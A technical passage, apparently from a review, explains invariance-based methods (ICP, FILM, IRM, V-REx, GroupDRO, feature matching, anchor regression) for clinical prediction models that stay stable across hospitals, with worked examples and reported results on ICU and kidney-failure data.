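Only {X1} passes, so ICP returns infection load. In the last row, which uses both predictors, the mean error is zero in each hospital, so a test must compare the variances to detect the instability. For yes-or-no outcomes such as death, Peters and colleagues suggest comparing only the mean errors, which makes it easier for unstable sets to pass.

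Now suppose patients arrived at both hospitals with the same average infection load. Organ damage would have the same mean and variance in A and B, so both the empty set and {X1} would pass. These two sets have no predictor in common, so ICP would return no predictors.

The hospitals would still differ in how consistently staff order tests, so ICP would still reject both sets that contain X2. The developer would learn that test ordering is unstable but would get no evidence that infection load is a cause. ICP can confirm a cause only if that cause, or something that influences it, varies across environments. A developer who only wants stable predictions could still use {X1}, since it passed and predicts better than the average outcome does, but the guarantee does not cover that choice.

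### Why ICP often returns nothing on health records

The most obvious obstacle is the amount of computation, because p predictors give 2^p sets to test. The 14 predictors that Singh and colleagues used for ICU mortality give 16,384 sets, which is manageable, but 51 predictors give about 2.3 quadrillion. At a million tests per second, testing them all would take 71 years.

Developers can limit the size of the sets. With at most five predictors per set, 51 candidates give about 2.6 million sets. Developers can also shortlist predictors first, for example with the lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. If the shortlist contains all the direct causes with probability at least 1 − α, the guarantee weakens only to 1 − 2α. But a shortlist based on predictive strength can easily leave out a stable predictor in favor of a spurious one. In simulations with 450 predictors,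 *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* reports that ICP with a shortlist of ten almost never found the exact stable set, mainly because of the shortlist.

ICP can return nothing when samples are too small or too large. With only 16 patients from each hospital in the example, the difference of 1 in mean organ damage has a standard error of 0.5. The empty set then passes about half the time, and when it does, ICP returns nothing. Large samples let the test detect even trivial differences between hospitals, and no two hospitals are exactly alike. Suppose better nursing in hospital B lowers organ damage by 0.05 at every level of infection, a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation. With 10,000 patients per hospital, that difference is 3.5 standard errors, so the test rejects {X1} along with every other set. ICP again returns nothing, although infection load is a stable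 predictor for any practical purpose.

Hidden confounders violate the premise that the outcome relates to its direct causes in the same way everywhere. Because the records capture severity only in part, the link between vasopressors and death depends on how freely a hospital gives the drugs. Leaving the drugs out does not help, because they affect survival and hospitals use them at different rates, so no set of predictors passes the test. In other cases some set does pass, and Peters and colleagues show that, under fairly general conditions, the result contains only direct or indirect causes of the outcome. This guarantee is weaker than the one available without hidden confounders, but it still excludes consequences of the outcome.

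Meinshausen's *Package {InvariantCausalPrediction}* documents the standard software, which includes a variant for hidden confounders. This variant assumes that the environments differ by additive shifts in the variables, which may not be true of a hospital with a different rule for starting a drug.

These problems are common in practice. In *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types*, Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2023) extended ICP to yes-or-no outcomes, counts and survival times, and applied it to about ten real data sets. Depending on the environments, they often found that either every set of predictors passed the invariance test or none did, and in both cases ICP selects no predictors.

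### A faster search, tested on kidney failure

Knight, Jobe and Duan (2025), in *Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models*, replace the search over sets of predictors with a single optimization. Their method, FILM, covers linear and logistic regression and lets each environment have its own intercept, so hospitals may differ in baseline risk as long as the coefficients of the stable predictors are the same. This requirement is weaker than ICP's and suits clinical data, but a new hospital's intercept is unknown until the hospital has outcome data of its own.

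FILM relies on how a model's errors relate to each predictor. If a model uses only stable predictors and has the right coefficients, its errors are uncorrelated with those predictors in every environment. The pooled regression in the two-hospital example (0.38·X1 + 0.62·X2) does not meet this condition. The covariance between its errors and test ordering is 0.23 in hospital A and −0.23 in hospital B. These covariances cancel in the pooled data, so ordinary training does not correct them.

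FILM squares these quantities before averaging them, so they can't cancel. It writes each coefficient as a product, β_j = a_j·b_j, where a_j lies between 0 and 1 and indicates whether predictor j is in the model. It then minimizes:

average loss + λ1 · average over environments of Σ a_j² · (G_j)² + λ2 · Σ a_j(1 − a_j)

G_j is the average product of predictor j and the model's error in one environment. The first penalty discourages using predictors related to the errors, and the second pushes each a_j toward 0 or 1. The algorithm updates a, b and the intercepts in turn, and a separate validation environment determines the penalty weights.

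Predictions depend only on the product of a_j and b_j, so a tiny a_j and a huge b_j can preserve an unstable predictor's coefficient while avoiding nearly all of the penalty. The result can therefore depend on where the algorithm starts, and Knight and colleagues try many starting points. In their simulations, FILM still did about as well as a regression restricted to the truly stable predictors.

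FILM did much worse with one corrupted environment added. The median error in its coefficients was 5.385 in every scenario, exactly the error of a model with all coefficients at zero. FILM had apparently discarded every predictor, much as ICP rejects every set of predictors when one hospital does not fit. A robust version, which uses the median across environments instead of the average, reduced the error to about 0.1 in linear models and 0.5 to 0.7 in logistic ones.

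Knight and colleagues then built a model for end-stage renal disease, in which the kidneys fail and the patient needs dialysis or a transplant. They used records from All of Us, a US National Institutes of Health research program that collects health data across the country. They included adults whose estimated kidney filtration rate was below 60, a sign of kidney damage, and who had no earlier diagnosis of end-stage disease. The 51 candidate predictors included demographic details and counts of diagnosis codes in the year before the first recorded creatinine test. They treated each state as an environment, training the model on patients from Pennsylvania, Massachusetts and New York (43 cases among 634 patients) and testing it on patients from Illinois (41 among 419) and Texas (16 among 272).

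The comparison included a pooled logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which shrinks coefficients but keeps all the predictors. It also included CoCo, an earlier invariance method that works best when the developer already knows some of the stable predictors. In a second run, Knight and colleagues added 338 patients from California to the training data and flipped each one's outcome with a probability of 50%, which turned the outcomes into noise. The AUROCs were:

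| Model | Illinois | Texas | Illinois, noisy data added | Texas, noisy data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled logistic regression | 0.779 | 0.691 | 0.603 | 0.513 |
| FILM | 0.837 | 0.782 | 0.531 | 0.607 |
| Robust FILM | 0.831 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.748 |
| CoCo | 0.661 | 0.479 | 0.340 | 0.465 |

Without the noisy data, FILM kept five predictors: serum creatinine, acquired hemolytic anemia, bacteremia (bacteria in the blood), kidney disease due to type 1 diabetes, and systemic sclerosis.

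The gains over pooled training, 0.06 in Illinois and 0.09 in Texas, are large for this field, but they come from few patients. By the usual approximation, the standard error of FILM's AUROC is about 0.04 in Illinois and 0.07 in Texas. Massachusetts was the validation environment, so the final coefficients came from only 33 cases in two states.

The choice of baseline also makes the gain hard to interpret. With so few cases, a model that keeps five predictors may beat one that keeps 51 simply because it overfits less. Comparison with a lasso trained on the pooled data, or with a model using creatinine alone, would have helped separate the benefit of stability from that of using fewer predictors. The comparison with noisy data is more convincing as a test of robustness, although a whole state with random outcomes is an extreme case.

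### Probabilities instead of a yes or no

ICP either keeps or discards each set of predictors, then loses much information by taking the intersection of the sets it keeps. Two Bayesian methods from 2025 report probabilities instead.

*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* assigns a probability to every set S:

p(S | data) ∝ p(S) · ∏ g(y | x_S) / p_e(y | x_S)

The product runs over all patients. The numerator is the probability of a patient's outcome under a model fitted to all environments together, and the denominator is the probability of that outcome under a model fitted only to the patient's own environment. If S is stable, the separate models fit no better than the shared one, and the ratio stays near 1. If S is unstable, the ratio shrinks as patients are added. The term p(S) is the prior, the probability of S before seeing the data.

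If we ignore sampling error, the expected product with 16 patients from each hospital in the original example is 1 for {X1}, about 0.15 for the empty set, about 0.04 for {X1, X2} and about 0.02 for {X2}. If all four sets start out equally likely, {X1} ends up with a probability of about 82%. With the same amount of data, ICP would have returned no predictors about half the time.

However, the Bayesian method cannot supply information that the environments lack. If infection load has the same average in both hospitals, the empty set and {X1} are equally probable. Infection load then has a 50% probability of belonging to the stable set, the same as at the start.

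An approximate version avoids searching over all sets of predictors and gives each predictor its own probability. On yeast data with 6,169 candidate genes for each target gene, gene-deletion experiments confirmed 371 of its predictions, about 5.5 times as many as for ICP with a shortlist. A larger share of its predictions were also correct.

When no set is perfectly stable, ICP with a large sample rejects every set, whereas the Bayesian probabilities concentrate on the set that comes closest to stability. A developer working with hospital data often wants that closest set. But the probabilities add up to 1 even when the best set is poor, so a high probability does not show that a set is stable enough to use. The Bayesian method also treats the fitted regressions as exact, so it can be overconfident in small samples.

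*Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (Madaleno, Sand and colleagues, 2025) fits one regression with all the predictors instead of comparing sets of them. Each environment has its own coefficients, and each predictor's coefficients come from a shared distribution, whose spread the model estimates. The method selects a predictor if its effect is clearly different from zero and its pooling factor is high enough. The pooling factor is near 1 when the coefficients barely differ between environments. In a simulation of how long buses wait at stops, the method found both true causes, the numbers of passengers getting on and off, from 500 observations per stop, while ICP found only the number getting on.

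Judging all predictors in one large regression is risky when some of them are consequences of the outcome. In the two-hospital example, adding test ordering to the regression makes the coefficient of infection load differ between the hospitals, so the pooling factor would mark the real cause as unstable. Madaleno and colleagues still report near-perfect recovery in simulations with ten predictors and up to 20 environments, but neither Bayesian paper includes a test on patient records. With health records, developers should at least remove obvious consequences of the outcome before using this method.

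### What a clinician can conclude from a selected set

Kook and colleagues applied their version of ICP to 9,105 critically ill adults in American hospitals, 68% of whom died during a follow-up of up to five and a half years. The environments were groups of patients with different numbers of other illnesses. The eight candidate predictors were age, sex, race, cancer, diabetes, dementia, a coma score and disease group. A survival model with all eight was clearly unstable (p < 0.0001). Only age and cancer appeared in every set that passed.

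If the assumptions hold, a clinician can conclude that age and cancer are probably causes of earlier death in these patients, and that no set of predictors without them had a stable relation to the outcome. One assumption is doubtful, because the number of other illnesses may affect survival directly. Kook and colleagues point out that no set should pass the test in that case. At least one set did pass, but this is reassuring only to the extent that the test could have detected a direct effect.

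The coma score may still be relevant, since it was a significant predictor in the full model. ICP left it out because at least one set of predictors without it passed the invariance test, with a p-value of 0.24. ICP controls how often it selects a false cause but doesn't limit how many real causes it misses, so clinicians can't conclude that an unselected predictor is harmless or uninformative.

Selecting a predictor also does not make it a target for treatment. Creatinine is in the kidney model because it measures how well the kidneys work, and lowering it without improving kidney function would not protect them. FILM has no equivalent of ICP's 95% guarantee, so its five predictors are candidates for stable prediction, not established causes. The evidence Knight and colleagues cite for bacteremia comes largely from kidney transplant recipients, most of whose own kidneys had already failed.

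A prediction model built from ICP's result alone may be unstable, because the intersection of several stable sets need not be stable. For example, age with cancer and age with diabetes might both pass while age alone fails. A safer choice is one of the sets that passed, preferably the one that predicts best. In an analysis of which American school pupils later earned a degree, Peters and colleagues found that 1,565 of 8,192 sets passed, yet only two predictors had a clear effect in all of them. A developer who used only those two would have lost much of the information in the accepted sets.

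In *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations*, Kabus, Kordtomeikel and colleagues (2026) applied ICP to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and multiple sclerosis without patient records. They asked a language model which of two invented patients was more similar to a third, and estimated correlations from its answers. The environments were short descriptions of patient populations in the prompt. As Kabus and colleagues note, the resulting causal links describe how the model answers. A clinician would need patient data from several real environments to know whether the same links hold in patients.

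## Training a model under a penalty for differences between environments

ICP chooses among predictors that someone has already named, such as age or creatinine. A neural network computes its own features from the raw record, so there is no list of candidate sets to test. Several methods instead build the preference for stability into training. Most of them minimize a total of this form:

error in the training environments + λ · (a measure of how much the environments differ)

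The developer uses the weight λ to set how much accuracy in the training hospitals to give up for stability. When λ = 0, the method is the same as training on the pooled data, provided the hospitals contribute equal numbers of patients.

The methods differ mainly in what they compare. In the two-hospital example, infection load (X1) causes organ damage (Y), and staff order tests (X2) in response to the damage. The table compares the stable rule, X1, with the unstable rule 0.8·X2:

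| Method | What should be equal across hospitals | 0.8·X2 in A and B | X1 in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | The gradient for rescaling the predictions (zero everywhere) | −0.32 and 0.32 | 0 and 0 |
| V-REx | The error | 0.24 and 0.76 | 1 and 1 |
| GroupDRO | Nothing; it minimizes the largest error | Largest: 0.76 | Largest: 1 |
| CORAL | The variances and covariances of the features | 1.44 and 1.92 | 1 and 1 |
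| Adversarial training | The whole distribution of the features | Means 0 and 0.8 | Means 0 and 1 |

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues split the model into two parts. Φ turns a patient's record into features, and w turns the features into a prediction. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same w is the best possible in every environment:

minimize Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w

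subject to: in every environment e, no other w gives a lower R_e

R_e is the risk, meaning the average error in environment e. With squared error or log loss, the constraint means that patients with the same feature values have the same average outcome in every hospital. This is weaker than the condition in ICP, which also requires the spread of the outcome to be the same.

The problem is hard to solve because checking any candidate Φ requires finding the best w in each hospital. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1 and measures whether a slightly larger or smaller multiplier would lower the error:

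minimize Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

The penalty is zero if rescaling the predictions would not improve them in any hospital. For a logistic model, where w multiplies the log-odds, this means that the calibration slope, calculated without an intercept, is 1 in every hospital.

With squared error, the derivative for a prediction f is 2·(E[f²] − E[f·Y]). For 0.8·X2, it is 2·(1.44 − 1.60) = −0.32 in hospital A, where the predictions are too small, and 2·(2.56 − 2.40) = 0.32 in hospital B, where they are too large. These two derivatives cancel in the pooled data, as do the covariances that FILM uses. For X1, the two expectations are equal in each hospital, so both derivatives are zero.

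The rule 0.8·X2 has a summed error of 1 and a sum of squared derivatives of 0.205, while X1 has 2 and 0. X1 therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective once λ exceeds about 4.9. Of all the rules of the form a·X1 + b·X2, only X1 and the rule that always predicts zero have no penalty in either hospital, and X1 has the lower error, so two hospitals are enough to single out X1 in this case.

Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated the method on images of handwritten digits, training networks to tell low digits from high ones. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, then colored each image so that color agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A network trained on the pooled data was 87.4% accurate in training and 17.1% accurate in the test environment. A network trained with IRMv1 was 70.8% accurate in training and 66.9%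 accurate in the test environment, where a network that saw only gray images reached 73.0%. The comparison favors IRMv1 because Arjovsky and colleagues chose its settings using accuracy in the test environment, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*

### Equal errors in every hospital

Risk extrapolation compares the errors themselves. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, start from the assumption that a new environment will differ from the training environments in the same ways as they differ from one another, but perhaps more strongly. If the error barely changes from one training environment to the next, it should also change little when those differences grow. Their simpler variant, V-REx, minimizes

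Σ R_e + β · Var(R_1, …, R_m)

The penalty can increase a model's error in the environment where it was most accurate. Switching from 0.8·X2 to X1 raises the error in hospital A from 0.24 to 1. The mean error across the two hospitals is 0.5 for 0.8·X2 and 1 for X1, and the variance is 0.0676 and zero, respectively. If the V-REx objective adds the weighted variance to the mean error, it is lower for X1 when the weight exceeds about 7.4. If it uses the sum of the errors, as in the original formula, this threshold doubles to about 14.8, so weights from different software may not be comparable.

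V-REx can help when hospitals differ only in their mix of patients, but IRM does not. The relation between predictors and outcome is already stable in that case, so IRM has nothing to correct, while V-REx still pushes a network to improve on the kinds of patients it predicts poorly. Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx beat IRM on versions of the colored digits in which the mix of digits or colors also changed. On four standard image collections, however, V-REx stayed within one percentage point of pooled training.

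V-REx does badly when the outcome is harder to predict in some hospitals than in others. Suppose the noise in organ damage had variance 4 in hospital B. The errors of X1 would then be 1 and 4, and those of 0.8·X2 would be 0.24 and 0.88. V-REx would choose the unstable rule, 0.8·X2, at any penalty weight, because its average error and the variance of its error between hospitals are both lower. The IRM derivative for X1 would still be zero in both hospitals, because the extra noise is unrelated to infection load. In simulations with this kind of noise, Krueger and colleagues found that IRM worked and V-REx performed poorly.

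Outcomes such as death are usually harder to predict in some environments than in others. In the MIMIC-III units that Suresh and colleagues described, 2.0% of cardiac surgery patients and 9.8% of medical patients died. A model that predicted these rates for everyone in each unit would have a log loss of about 0.10 in the first unit and 0.32 in the second. Better predictors would lower both losses but generally not make them equal. V-REx can therefore penalize a perfectly stable mortality model only because one unit has sicker patients.

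### Protecting the worst environment

GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the error in whichever environment has the largest:

minimize max(R_1, …, R_m)

This method does not require anything to be equal across environments. Of the two rules in the table, it selects 0.8·X2, whose worst error is 0.76, compared with 1 for X1. If both predictors can be used, the result is 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2, which is hospital B's regression and has errors of 0.31 in A and 0.50 in B. At the new hospital from the original example, where test ordering is very noisy (s² = 9), this rule has an error of 2.5, compared with 3.56 for pooled training and 1 for X1.

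Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, a rule that minimizes the worst error across environments also satisfies the conditions for minimizing some weighted average of the environments' errors. So GroupDRO in effect changes how much each hospital counts. That protects against a new mixture of patients like those in A and B, but not against a hospital whose staff behave differently from both.

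A further difficulty is that large networks can fit every group in the training data almost perfectly. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks to recognize hair color in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. With standard settings, both pooled training and GroupDRO fitted the training photographs so closely that no group had a meaningfully larger training error than the others. Both were 41.1% accurate on the worst group in new photographs. When a much stronger penalty on the size of the network's weights prevented this close fit, GroupDRO's accuracy on that group rose to 86.7%, while pooled training's fell to 37.8%.

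The penalties in IRMv1 and V-REx also fall to zero when a network reproduces every training outcome exactly. A developer who trains a large network on a few thousand ICU stays therefore needs to limit overfitting for any of these methods to have an effect. Training errors are least reliable for small hospitals, so Sagawa and colleagues suggest adding C/√n to each group's error, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes. This gives small groups more weight in training.

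### Matching the distribution of features

Other methods are designed to give the features the same distribution in every environment. Researchers developed most of them for domain adaptation, where unlabeled data from the target hospital are available. If the target hospital has supplied no data, a developer can still match the features across the training hospitals, but the match may not extend to the target hospital.

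*Deep CORAL* (2016) compares the covariance matrices of a network's features in two environments. Its penalty is the sum of the squared differences between their entries, divided by 4d², where d is the number of features. If 0.8·X2 is the only feature, the penalty in the two-hospital example is (1.92 − 1.44)²/4, or about 0.06. If X1 is the only feature, the penalty is zero because infection load has the same spread in both hospitals. Its average is higher in hospital B, but the penalty does not depend on averages. If infection load also varied more in hospital B, the penalty for X1 would be above zero too.

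Adversarial training compares whole distributions. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a second network learns to predict from the features which environment, such as a hospital, a patient came from. A gradient reversal layer passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the second network's gradient by −1 during backpropagation, so training changes the features to make the hospital harder to identify. Ideally, the final features predict the outcome but contain no information about the hospital.

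In the two-hospital example, no useful linear feature meets that standard. The average of a·X1 + b·X2 is the same in both hospitals only if b = −a, and the variance then differs unless a and b are both zero. A strong enough penalty would therefore make the model discard infection load, even though its relation to organ damage is the same in A and B.

The same problem arises when hospitals have different disease rates. If the features have the same distribution in two units, any model that uses only those features predicts the same average risk in both. With true rates of 2.0% and 9.8%, that average can't be correct for both units. If the model gives yes-or-no predictions, it flags the same share of patients in each unit, so its error rates in the two units must add up to at least 7.8 percentage points. Medical patients die more often largely because they are sicker, and the penalty removes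 the evidence of that from the features.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved a general lower bound of this kind for feature-matching methods in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019). *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) notes that when outcome rates differ between two environments, the bound on the combined error rises as the match improves. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes this effect in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with images of digits. Accuracy in the target environment first rose quickly and then fell as training continued, while accuracy in the original environment kept improving. The fall was more pronounced when the label frequencies differed more.

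Matching the distributions across environments can prevent accurate prediction even when outcome rates are equal. Zhao and colleagues give an example with a single measurement that is evenly spread between −1 and 0 in one environment and between 1 and 2 in the other. The outcome occurs above −0.5 in the first and below 1.5 in the second, so half the cases in each environment have it. A rule that predicts the outcome for all values between −0.5 and 1.5 is always right. Shifting both ranges onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes the distributions match perfectly, but the outcome then occurs in the upper half of the interval in the first environment and in the lower half in the second, so any rule that is right for one is wrong for the other. Albumin is a similar clinical case because its links to death in Dresden and Boston are opposite.

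Some methods match features across environments only among patients with the same outcome, which allows disease rates to differ. This suits predictors that are consequences of the disease, if the disease produces them in the same way everywhere, but it can fail for causes such as infection load (X1). Hospital B admits patients with more infection than hospital A does, so at the same level of organ damage, B's patients have an average infection load 0.5 higher. Matching within outcomes would penalize the use of X1 because of that difference.

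### When IRMv1 accepts an unstable predictor

Kamath and colleagues showed that IRMv1 can miss the stable solution even with unlimited data. In their example, Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and there are two predictors with the same possible values. X1 agrees with Y 90% of the time everywhere. X2 agrees 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. They calculated half the mean squared error for each method:

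| Environment | Pooled training | Full IRM | IRMv1, λ → ∞ | Always predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, X2 agrees 80% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Training, X2 agrees 75% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Test, X2 agrees 10% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 does worse than pooled training in the test environment, and its reliance on X2 grows with λ. Full IRM requires each value of the features to correspond to the same expected outcome in every environment. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the predictions together would reduce the loss in each environment. This gives one equation per environment, and some unstable predictors satisfy all of them. Adding training environments does not help here if X2 agrees with Y more than 72% of the time in each of them.

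The same weakness appears in the two-hospital example once the model can add a constant. The rule 0.54·X1 + 0.55·X2 − 0.27 has practically no IRMv1 penalty in either hospital. Its errors are 0.36 and 0.55, well below those of X1 alone, so it has a lower IRMv1 objective than X1 alone however large λ is. At the new hospital, where s² = 9, its error is 3.0, not much lower than the error from pooled training.

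This rule's average prediction is too low by 0.27 in A and 0.18 in B, so it is worth checking the average prediction in each hospital as well as the calibration slope. If w also includes a constant, and the penalty covers the gradient for that constant, only X1 passes in both hospitals. Adding a constant does not fix a similar problem in V-REx, where a rule that uses X2 can still pass because 0.36·X1 + 0.41·X2 + 0.38 has an error of 0.59 in both hospitals.

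Kamath and colleagues proved that full IRM needs only two environments to find the stable solution in their example, so the objection applies to the IRMv1 shortcut rather than to IRM itself. When they trained models on a colored-digit version of the example, IRMv1 did about as well as pooled training, not worse, although the gap they had predicted became clearer once the network processed digit and color separately.

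Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, instead blame the IRM condition itself. They reverse it, requiring that patients with the same outcome have the same average feature value in every environment. They prove that the practical version of their method finds stable predictors in general linear problems if there are enough environments, and it clearly beat IRMv1 in their experiments on images. But with only hospitals A and B, their condition would favor test ordering, the wrong predictor. At a given level of organ damage, average test ordering is the same in both hospitals, because the staff in B are less consistent but do not order more tests overall. Average infection load, however, differs between the hospitals. The direction of cause and effect therefore matters when choosing between the two conditions.

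IRMv1 is also sensitive to the size of the true coefficients. In *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, Xiao and Madhyastha (2021) repeated a standard simulation with different true coefficients. IRMv1 did better than pooled training in every setting when the coefficients were mostly near 1, the value at which it fixes w, and worse in every setting when they were much smaller. They did not establish why, but poor optimization may be part of the explanation. There is no particular reason to expect clinical coefficients to be near 1.

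Small samples also bias the penalty upward. In the two-hospital example with N patients per hospital, chance alone gives X1 an expected penalty of about 12/N. At N = 50 that is 0.24, more than the true penalty of 0.205 for 0.8·X2. Arjovsky and colleagues remove this bias by multiplying the gradients from two separate random batches of patients instead of squaring one gradient. The estimate is then right on average but still noisy in a hospital with few deaths.

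### How many hospitals, and how different

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a yes-or-no outcome with two kinds of features: stable features, which have the same relation to the outcome in every environment, and environmental features, whose relation to it changes between environments. They assumed unlimited data from each environment, so their objections to invariant risk minimization don't depend on small samples.

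When the data are a linear mixture of stable and unstable features and the model is linear, IRM needs more environments than there are unstable features. With fewer, the unstable features can combine into something that looks stable. Suppose lactate orders separate patients who die from survivors by 1 unit in hospital A and 3 units in hospital B, while blood culture orders separate them by 3 units in A and 1 in B. If the noise is the same in both hospitals, the sum of the two separates the groups by 4 units in each. The IRM penalty does not rule out the sum, and a model that includes it has a lower training error than one with stable features alone, because the sum adds information about the outcome. In a third hospital, each test might separate the groups by only 1 unit, so the sum would separate them by 2 units instead of 4.

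By this count, the ten largest hospitals in the study by Singh and colleagues could rule out at most nine unstable features. An ICU record can easily contain more than nine traces of local habits. Arjovsky and colleagues had already derived a required number of environments that grows with the number of dimensions, but they called it pessimistic because two or three environments were enough in their experiments. That result is consistent with the count here, since their colored digits had only one unstable feature. The number of unstable features in hospital records is unknown, which is a reason to remove obvious traces of staff behavior before training.

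Rosenfeld and colleagues' second result concerns networks that can learn any function. They describe a model that uses only the stable features for patients who resemble those in a training hospital, and all the features for everyone else. With many environmental features, almost every training patient is in the first group, so the penalty is close to zero and the model looks stable. At a sufficiently different hospital, nearly all patients are in the second group, where the model makes the same predictions as one trained on the pooled data. If the unstable associations are reversed there and strong enough, the model misclassifies nearly every patient. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend both results to V-REx and similar penalties.

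Critics of these penalties argue that pooled training should do just as well if the training hospitals cover the full range of possible hospitals. If they don't, the critics say, the penalty cannot control what a flexible network does at hospitals unlike those in the training data, which are the hospitals researchers designed the penalty for.

The construction shows that such a model exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which allows the network to memorize them. Whether hospitals overlap enough depends on how much of the record the model uses. Most single measurements have similar distributions in MIMIC-IV and eICU, but Schrouff and colleagues' classifier could usually tell two groups of ICUs apart once it had thousands of treatment variables. A model that uses a small set of common measurements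 is therefore less prone to this failure than one that uses the complete record.

### An ICU experiment with a constructed shift

Even when health records contain the group labels that a penalty needs, the labels are often missing for some patients. Goldstein, Puli and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Learning Invariant Representations with Missing Data*, using a method that compares patients with the same outcome and matches the model's scores between those recorded as white and all others. The penalty was the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two distributions. For suitable versions of the measure, this distance is zero only when the distributions are identical.

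The simplest way to handle missing race labels is to calculate the penalty only from patients whose race is recorded. Goldstein and colleagues proved that scores can match among these patients but not among all patients, or the reverse. One alternative is to estimate the missing labels from the predictors and the outcome. Another is to give more weight to labeled patients who resemble those without a label. A doubly robust estimate combines these two methods and is valid in large samples if either of the underlying models is right.

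They used MIMIC to predict whether patients who had spent at least a day in intensive care would stay more than 2.5 days. The predictors were demographic details and first-day laboratory values and vital signs. They created an artificial shift between the training and test data. In the training data, most long-stay patients were not white and most short-stay patients were white, and they reversed this pattern in the test data. To create missing labels, they hid race for about 80% of the patients who were not male, but the outcome was never missing.

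| Penalty | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| From patients with recorded race only | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| From all patients, with no labels hidden | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| With estimated labels | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Doubly robust | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The penalty worked as well with estimated labels as with complete ones, but even with complete labels it raised the ICU model's test accuracy by only 2 percentage points. In a similar experiment with textured digits, the penalty with complete labels raised test accuracy from 13% to 74%. The ICU model had lost much less accuracy to begin with, falling only from 71% to 64% without a penalty. The doubly robust estimate did worse than no penalty, which Goldstein and colleagues attribute to its high variance during training.

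Patients were selected so that the link between race and length of stay would reverse, the kind of change the method is designed to withstand. The method's guarantee assumes that the share of long stays and the distribution of measurements among patients of the same race and outcome are the same in every environment. Both would usually differ at another hospital.

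## Anchor regression and related methods for hidden confounding

When the records capture severity of illness only in part, ICP may find no stable set of predictors. Anchor regression is meant for this situation. It allows some instability and lets the developer choose how much accuracy in familiar hospitals to give up for protection in unfamiliar ones. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Anchor regression* as a compromise between ordinary regression, which predicts best when nothing changes, and a model built on causal effects, which can be needlessly inaccurate when hospitals differ only moderately.

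Anchor regression needs an anchor, which is a recorded variable, such as the hospital or year of admission, that identifies a source of differences in the data. The model uses the anchor only during training, so it can make predictions in a hospital that has no value for the anchor.

### The penalty on average errors

Take a linear model with coefficients b, so that a patient's error is Y − Xb, and let the anchor be the hospital. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

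average squared error = W(b) + B(b)

W(b) is the variance of the errors within hospitals. B(b) is the part that the anchor explains: take the mean error in each hospital, square it, and average over hospitals in proportion to their patients. Anchor regression minimizes

average squared error + (γ − 1)·B(b) = W(b) + γ·B(b)

For an anchor such as the year, B(b) is the mean square of what a linear regression on the anchor predicts about the errors.

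At γ = 1 the penalty disappears, leaving ordinary pooled regression. As γ grows, the penalty pushes the mean error in every hospital closer to zero, and in the limit the method becomes instrumental-variable regression. This technique estimates a causal effect from the variation that an outside factor, the instrument, produces in a predictor. For example, if hospitals differ in how freely they give a drug but not in how ill their patients are, comparing hospital averages removes the confounding by severity.

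To fit anchor regression, the developer centers every variable, including the outcome, adds (√γ − 1) times the variable's average in the patient's hospital to each patient's value, and runs ordinary least squares on the result.

Noisy outcomes in one hospital can sway V-REx and GroupDRO. Londschien (2026) points out in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* that the anchor penalty avoids this because it depends only on mean errors. A medical unit with unpredictable patients adds to the penalty only if the model's predictions there are too high or too low on average.

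### Two ICU units with a hidden confounder

Suppose X is the dose of a diuretic, a drug that makes patients pass more urine, and Y is the later rise in creatinine. Both are on arbitrary scales and centered at zero. Raising the dose by 1 raises creatinine by 1. Unrecorded severity also increases both, because staff give more of the drug to sicker patients. The average dose is 0.5 in one ICU unit and −0.5 in the other, since staff in the first prescribe more freely, but patients are equally ill in both:

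| | Within units | Between units |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of X | 1 | 0.25 |
| Covariance of X and Y | 1.5 | 0.25 |

Within a unit the slope is 1.5, of which 0.5 comes from severity. Between units it is 0.25/0.25 = 1, the true effect. If the influences on creatinine other than the dose have variance 1, the two parts of the error are W(b) = 3 − 3b + b² and B(b) = 0.25·(1 − b)². Setting the derivative of W(b) + γ·B(b) to zero gives

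b = (1.5 + 0.25γ) / (1 + 0.25γ)

The slope is 1.40 at γ = 1 and 1.22 at γ = 5, and it tends to 1.00. The next table shows the mean squared error of these three slopes in units whose average dose lies at different distances from zero:

| Slope | 0.5 (training units) | 1.12 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 (γ = 1) | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.40 |
| 1.22 (γ = 5) | 0.84 | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| 1.00 (γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

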